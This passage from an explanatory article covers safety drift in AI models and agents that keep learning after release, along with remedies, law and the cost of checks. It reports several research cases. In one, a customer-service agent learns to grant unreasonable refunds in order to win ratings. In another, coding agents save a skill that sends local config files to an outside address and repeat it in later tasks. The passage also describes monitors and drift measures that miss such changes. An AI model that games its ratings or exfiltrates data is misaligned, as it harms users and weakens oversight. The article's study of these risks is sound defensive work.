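L_safe trains the model on supplied answers that refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. L_match penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions on the same examples. On Mistral, using only L_safe cut compliance with harmful requests to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's level, but raised refusals of harmless requests that looked dangerous by 53.4 points. Using only L_match left compliance 5.4 points below the original level and raised these refusals by 5.1 points.

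The second method suits a developer that wants the adapted model to keep its tested behaviour. It added only about 10% more training steps and prevented most of the damage, but the adapted model still needs retesting. The method also preserves any faults the original model had. When the team used both methods together, needless refusals rose while scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so a company that looked only at coding performance wouldn't have noticed the extra refusals.

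A single safety retest may not be conclusive either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automatic judges are unreliable on such answers. It also found that the choice of test or judge could change the conclusions about a model.

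### Safety after months of notes

An agent can become less safe as it learns, even if its weights are frozen. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on a fixed 480-billion-parameter model work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so part of the drop in refusals might come from having any long text about coding in the context.

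The same team simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating for giving a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, a simple example of how a job's rewards can change what an agent pursues. Ten test requests are very few, but the timing is informative because a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. By contrast, safety declined gradually in models that trained themselves on their own data.

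*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks how harmful procedures carry over from one task to another through saved skills. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard set-up on a fresh copy of the code. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the files out again.

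Mao and colleagues ran 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method on 25 sequences of tasks. They then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results are weak evidence of how the products would behave with their usual models. The sequences were also severe, because nine of the 18 learning tasks were malicious. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

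This result need not conflict with the fall in the coding agent's refusals after ordinary software repairs, because the two experiments tested different things. Shao and colleagues gave their agent harmful requests after harmless experience, while Mao and colleagues gave theirs harmless requests. An assistant could therefore remain safe for honest users while becoming more useful to dishonest ones. Other work supports this concern. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes similar before-and-after tests in web and household tasks, again with the model unchanged. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude that harmless experience can reduce safety in both settings.

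### The case for lighter checks

If an assistant's lessons are in text, a reviewer or another model can read them before they affect anything. The 2026 series points out that such a memory gives monitors something to inspect besides the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Mao and colleagues tested this with SafeEvolve, which looks for dangerous passages when the agent saves a skill, deletes them, and ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one. SafeEvolve-UP also checks that a repaired skill still does its job. The table converts their percentages into counts for the 150 harmless tasks in the new sessions:

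| Treatment of saved skills | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32 | 80 |
| Same system, judging usefulness only | 12 | 108 |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 | 78 |

Reading the skills helped, but much of the reduction came from managing the library better, without considering safety. The version that judged only usefulness completed far more tasks than the others. A company might reasonably prefer it for low-risk work and choose SafeEvolve-UP where the assistant handles passwords or customer data. However, readable text isn't always easy to judge. An automatic judge gave the unsafe skills in the unchecked system an average of 3.94 out of 5 for how legitimate their dangerous steps looked.

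Telling an agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules also helped. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, this raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Learning after release can also let developers fix faults sooner. A developer that finds unsafe behaviour in a frozen model may have to rely on a changed system prompt until the next release, while one with an established update process could correct the model within hours. Respondents to the safety survey listed cheaper repairs among the possible benefits. The same process can introduce a new fault just as quickly, so the benefit depends on testing each correction.

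A full safety evaluation after every edit would be excessive for an assistant that can only add naming rules and folder locations to a short file. A program could check that each entry has the expected form and contains no web addresses or commands. If the file can hold whole procedures, as in Mao and colleagues' experiments, an entry can change what the assistant does with data, so it should get a proper review.

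### What each remedy measures and who pays

The Oxford article proposes drift limits, update logs, a separation between stable and changeable parts, and continuous certification, but says that none of them is fully developed.

A drift limit measures how far the current system has moved from the tested one, and triggers a new evaluation when the distance is too large. The provider has to keep the original model and run both on the same prompts. But the distance doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. Suppose one update changes the answers to 50 of 1,000 test prompts, all to follow a new naming convention. Another changes only five, but all five are harmful requests that the model used to refuse. A limit of 2% would trigger a new evaluation for the harmless update but not for the dangerous one. The limit should therefore apply separately to the behaviour that matters, as L_match does by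 including harmful requests among its examples.

Internal measurements might detect such changes earlier. The Oxford article suggests checking the mechanisms behind refusal after every batch of updates, which could mean watching about 50 features instead of testing thousands of prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results are discouraging for the simplest form of this idea. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, which other researchers had linked to refusal. Training on safe answers moved this measure further from its original value than matching the old predictions did, yet produced fewer harmful answers, so an alarm based on the measure could have gone off for a model that had become safer. On Llama, most refusals survived even when the researchers removed the measured pattern from the model's activity.

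Update logs record what a system learned and when, so they help to explain a failure after it has happened. Shao and colleagues used the log to trace the refund problem to a particular customer. Storage is inexpensive, but the provider has to pay people or models to read the logs, and the client loses some privacy because the logs may contain its code. Logs are less informative about changes to weights, since a single update can combine thousands of sessions. Recording which examples produced the largest gradients could help, because Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that these examples damaged safety more than those with moderate gradients. A repair also involves more than finding the source, because a bad note may already have influenced other notes and skills. Chen and colleagues found little research on removing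 the affected notes and skills or on testing the system again after learning resumes.

Separating stable from changeable parts restricts where learning can happen but doesn't measure anything. It takes design work from the developer and may slow learning. The main benefit is that removing an adapter or a memory file restores the tested system. The separation doesn't guarantee that the combined system is safe, since the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 points even with every weight frozen.

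Repeated certification is the only one of the four that directly tests the current system's behaviour. It is also the most expensive for the provider, and outside auditors would need continuing access. Its precision depends on how many tests the budget allows. If a system handles 240 randomly chosen harmful requests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. The timing of checks also needs to depend on how much experience the system has gained and what kind, because fixed monthly checks could easily miss a sudden change like the one at round 60.

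Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test every version of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose running many copies through long simulated histories before release, testing them at intervals, and using the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change. This would make much of the checking a one-time effort that serves all customers. The approach may fail if small differences between systems grow quickly. If the difference between two nearly identical assistants doubled every week, measuring their starting states twice as precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only one week. The simulations could also miss rare histories that lead to lasting bad behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend designing systems whose learning is easier to predict, and pausing or reversing that learning when the monitor's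 predictions become uncertain.

### How the law treats planned changes

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to assess them against its requirements before sale. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

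US medical-device law takes a similar approach. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under Food and Drug Administration guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. For example, a company could plan to retrain a scan reader on images from new machines and release the retrained version only if it still detects a set share of tumours.

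Both laws favour bounded updates, because a provider can describe and test those in advance. They would be hard to apply to an assistant that might learn almost anything from its users. An ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside both laws. The EU has separate duties for general-purpose models, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Adapting a model to one company's repository takes far less. For most such products, the work of checking each adapted version will therefore depend more on the developer's own standards and its customers' demands than on the law.

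### Checking costs in the break-even calculation

In the example with 2 million dollars of extra training, the developer saved 400 dollars on each company and broke even after 5,000. Suppose each adapted version now needs a 150-dollar safety check that the slower route avoids. The saving falls to 250 dollars, and the break-even point rises to

2,000,000 / (400 − 150) = 8,000 companies.

At 600 new companies a month, the developer needs more than 13 months to reach that number, up from a little over eight. If it replaces the model after a year, it will be $200,000 short instead of $880,000 ahead.

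That allows for one check per company. An assistant that keeps learning may need more:

| Extra checks per company | Saving per company | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | 5,000 companies |
| One | $250 | 8,000 companies |
| Two | $100 | 20,000 companies |
| Three | −$50 | Never |

A developer with many clients could spend money in advance to reduce these costs. If 400,000 dollars of simulations and monitoring let it check only one version in five, the average cost of checking would fall from 150 to 30 dollars per company. With a total investment of 2.4 million dollars and a saving of 370 dollars per company, the developer would break even at about 6,500 companies. It would have to trust the monitor to identify the versions that need a check.

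The formula should include only the difference in checking costs between the two routes. If the slower route is ordinary fine-tuning, its adapted versions probably need the same $150 check, and the break-even point stays at 5,000 companies. If the slower route instead stores lessons in files, the experiments with saved skills suggest that those files should be checked too. If that review costs $60 per company, checking costs $90 more per company on the faster route, which then breaks even at about 6,450 companies.
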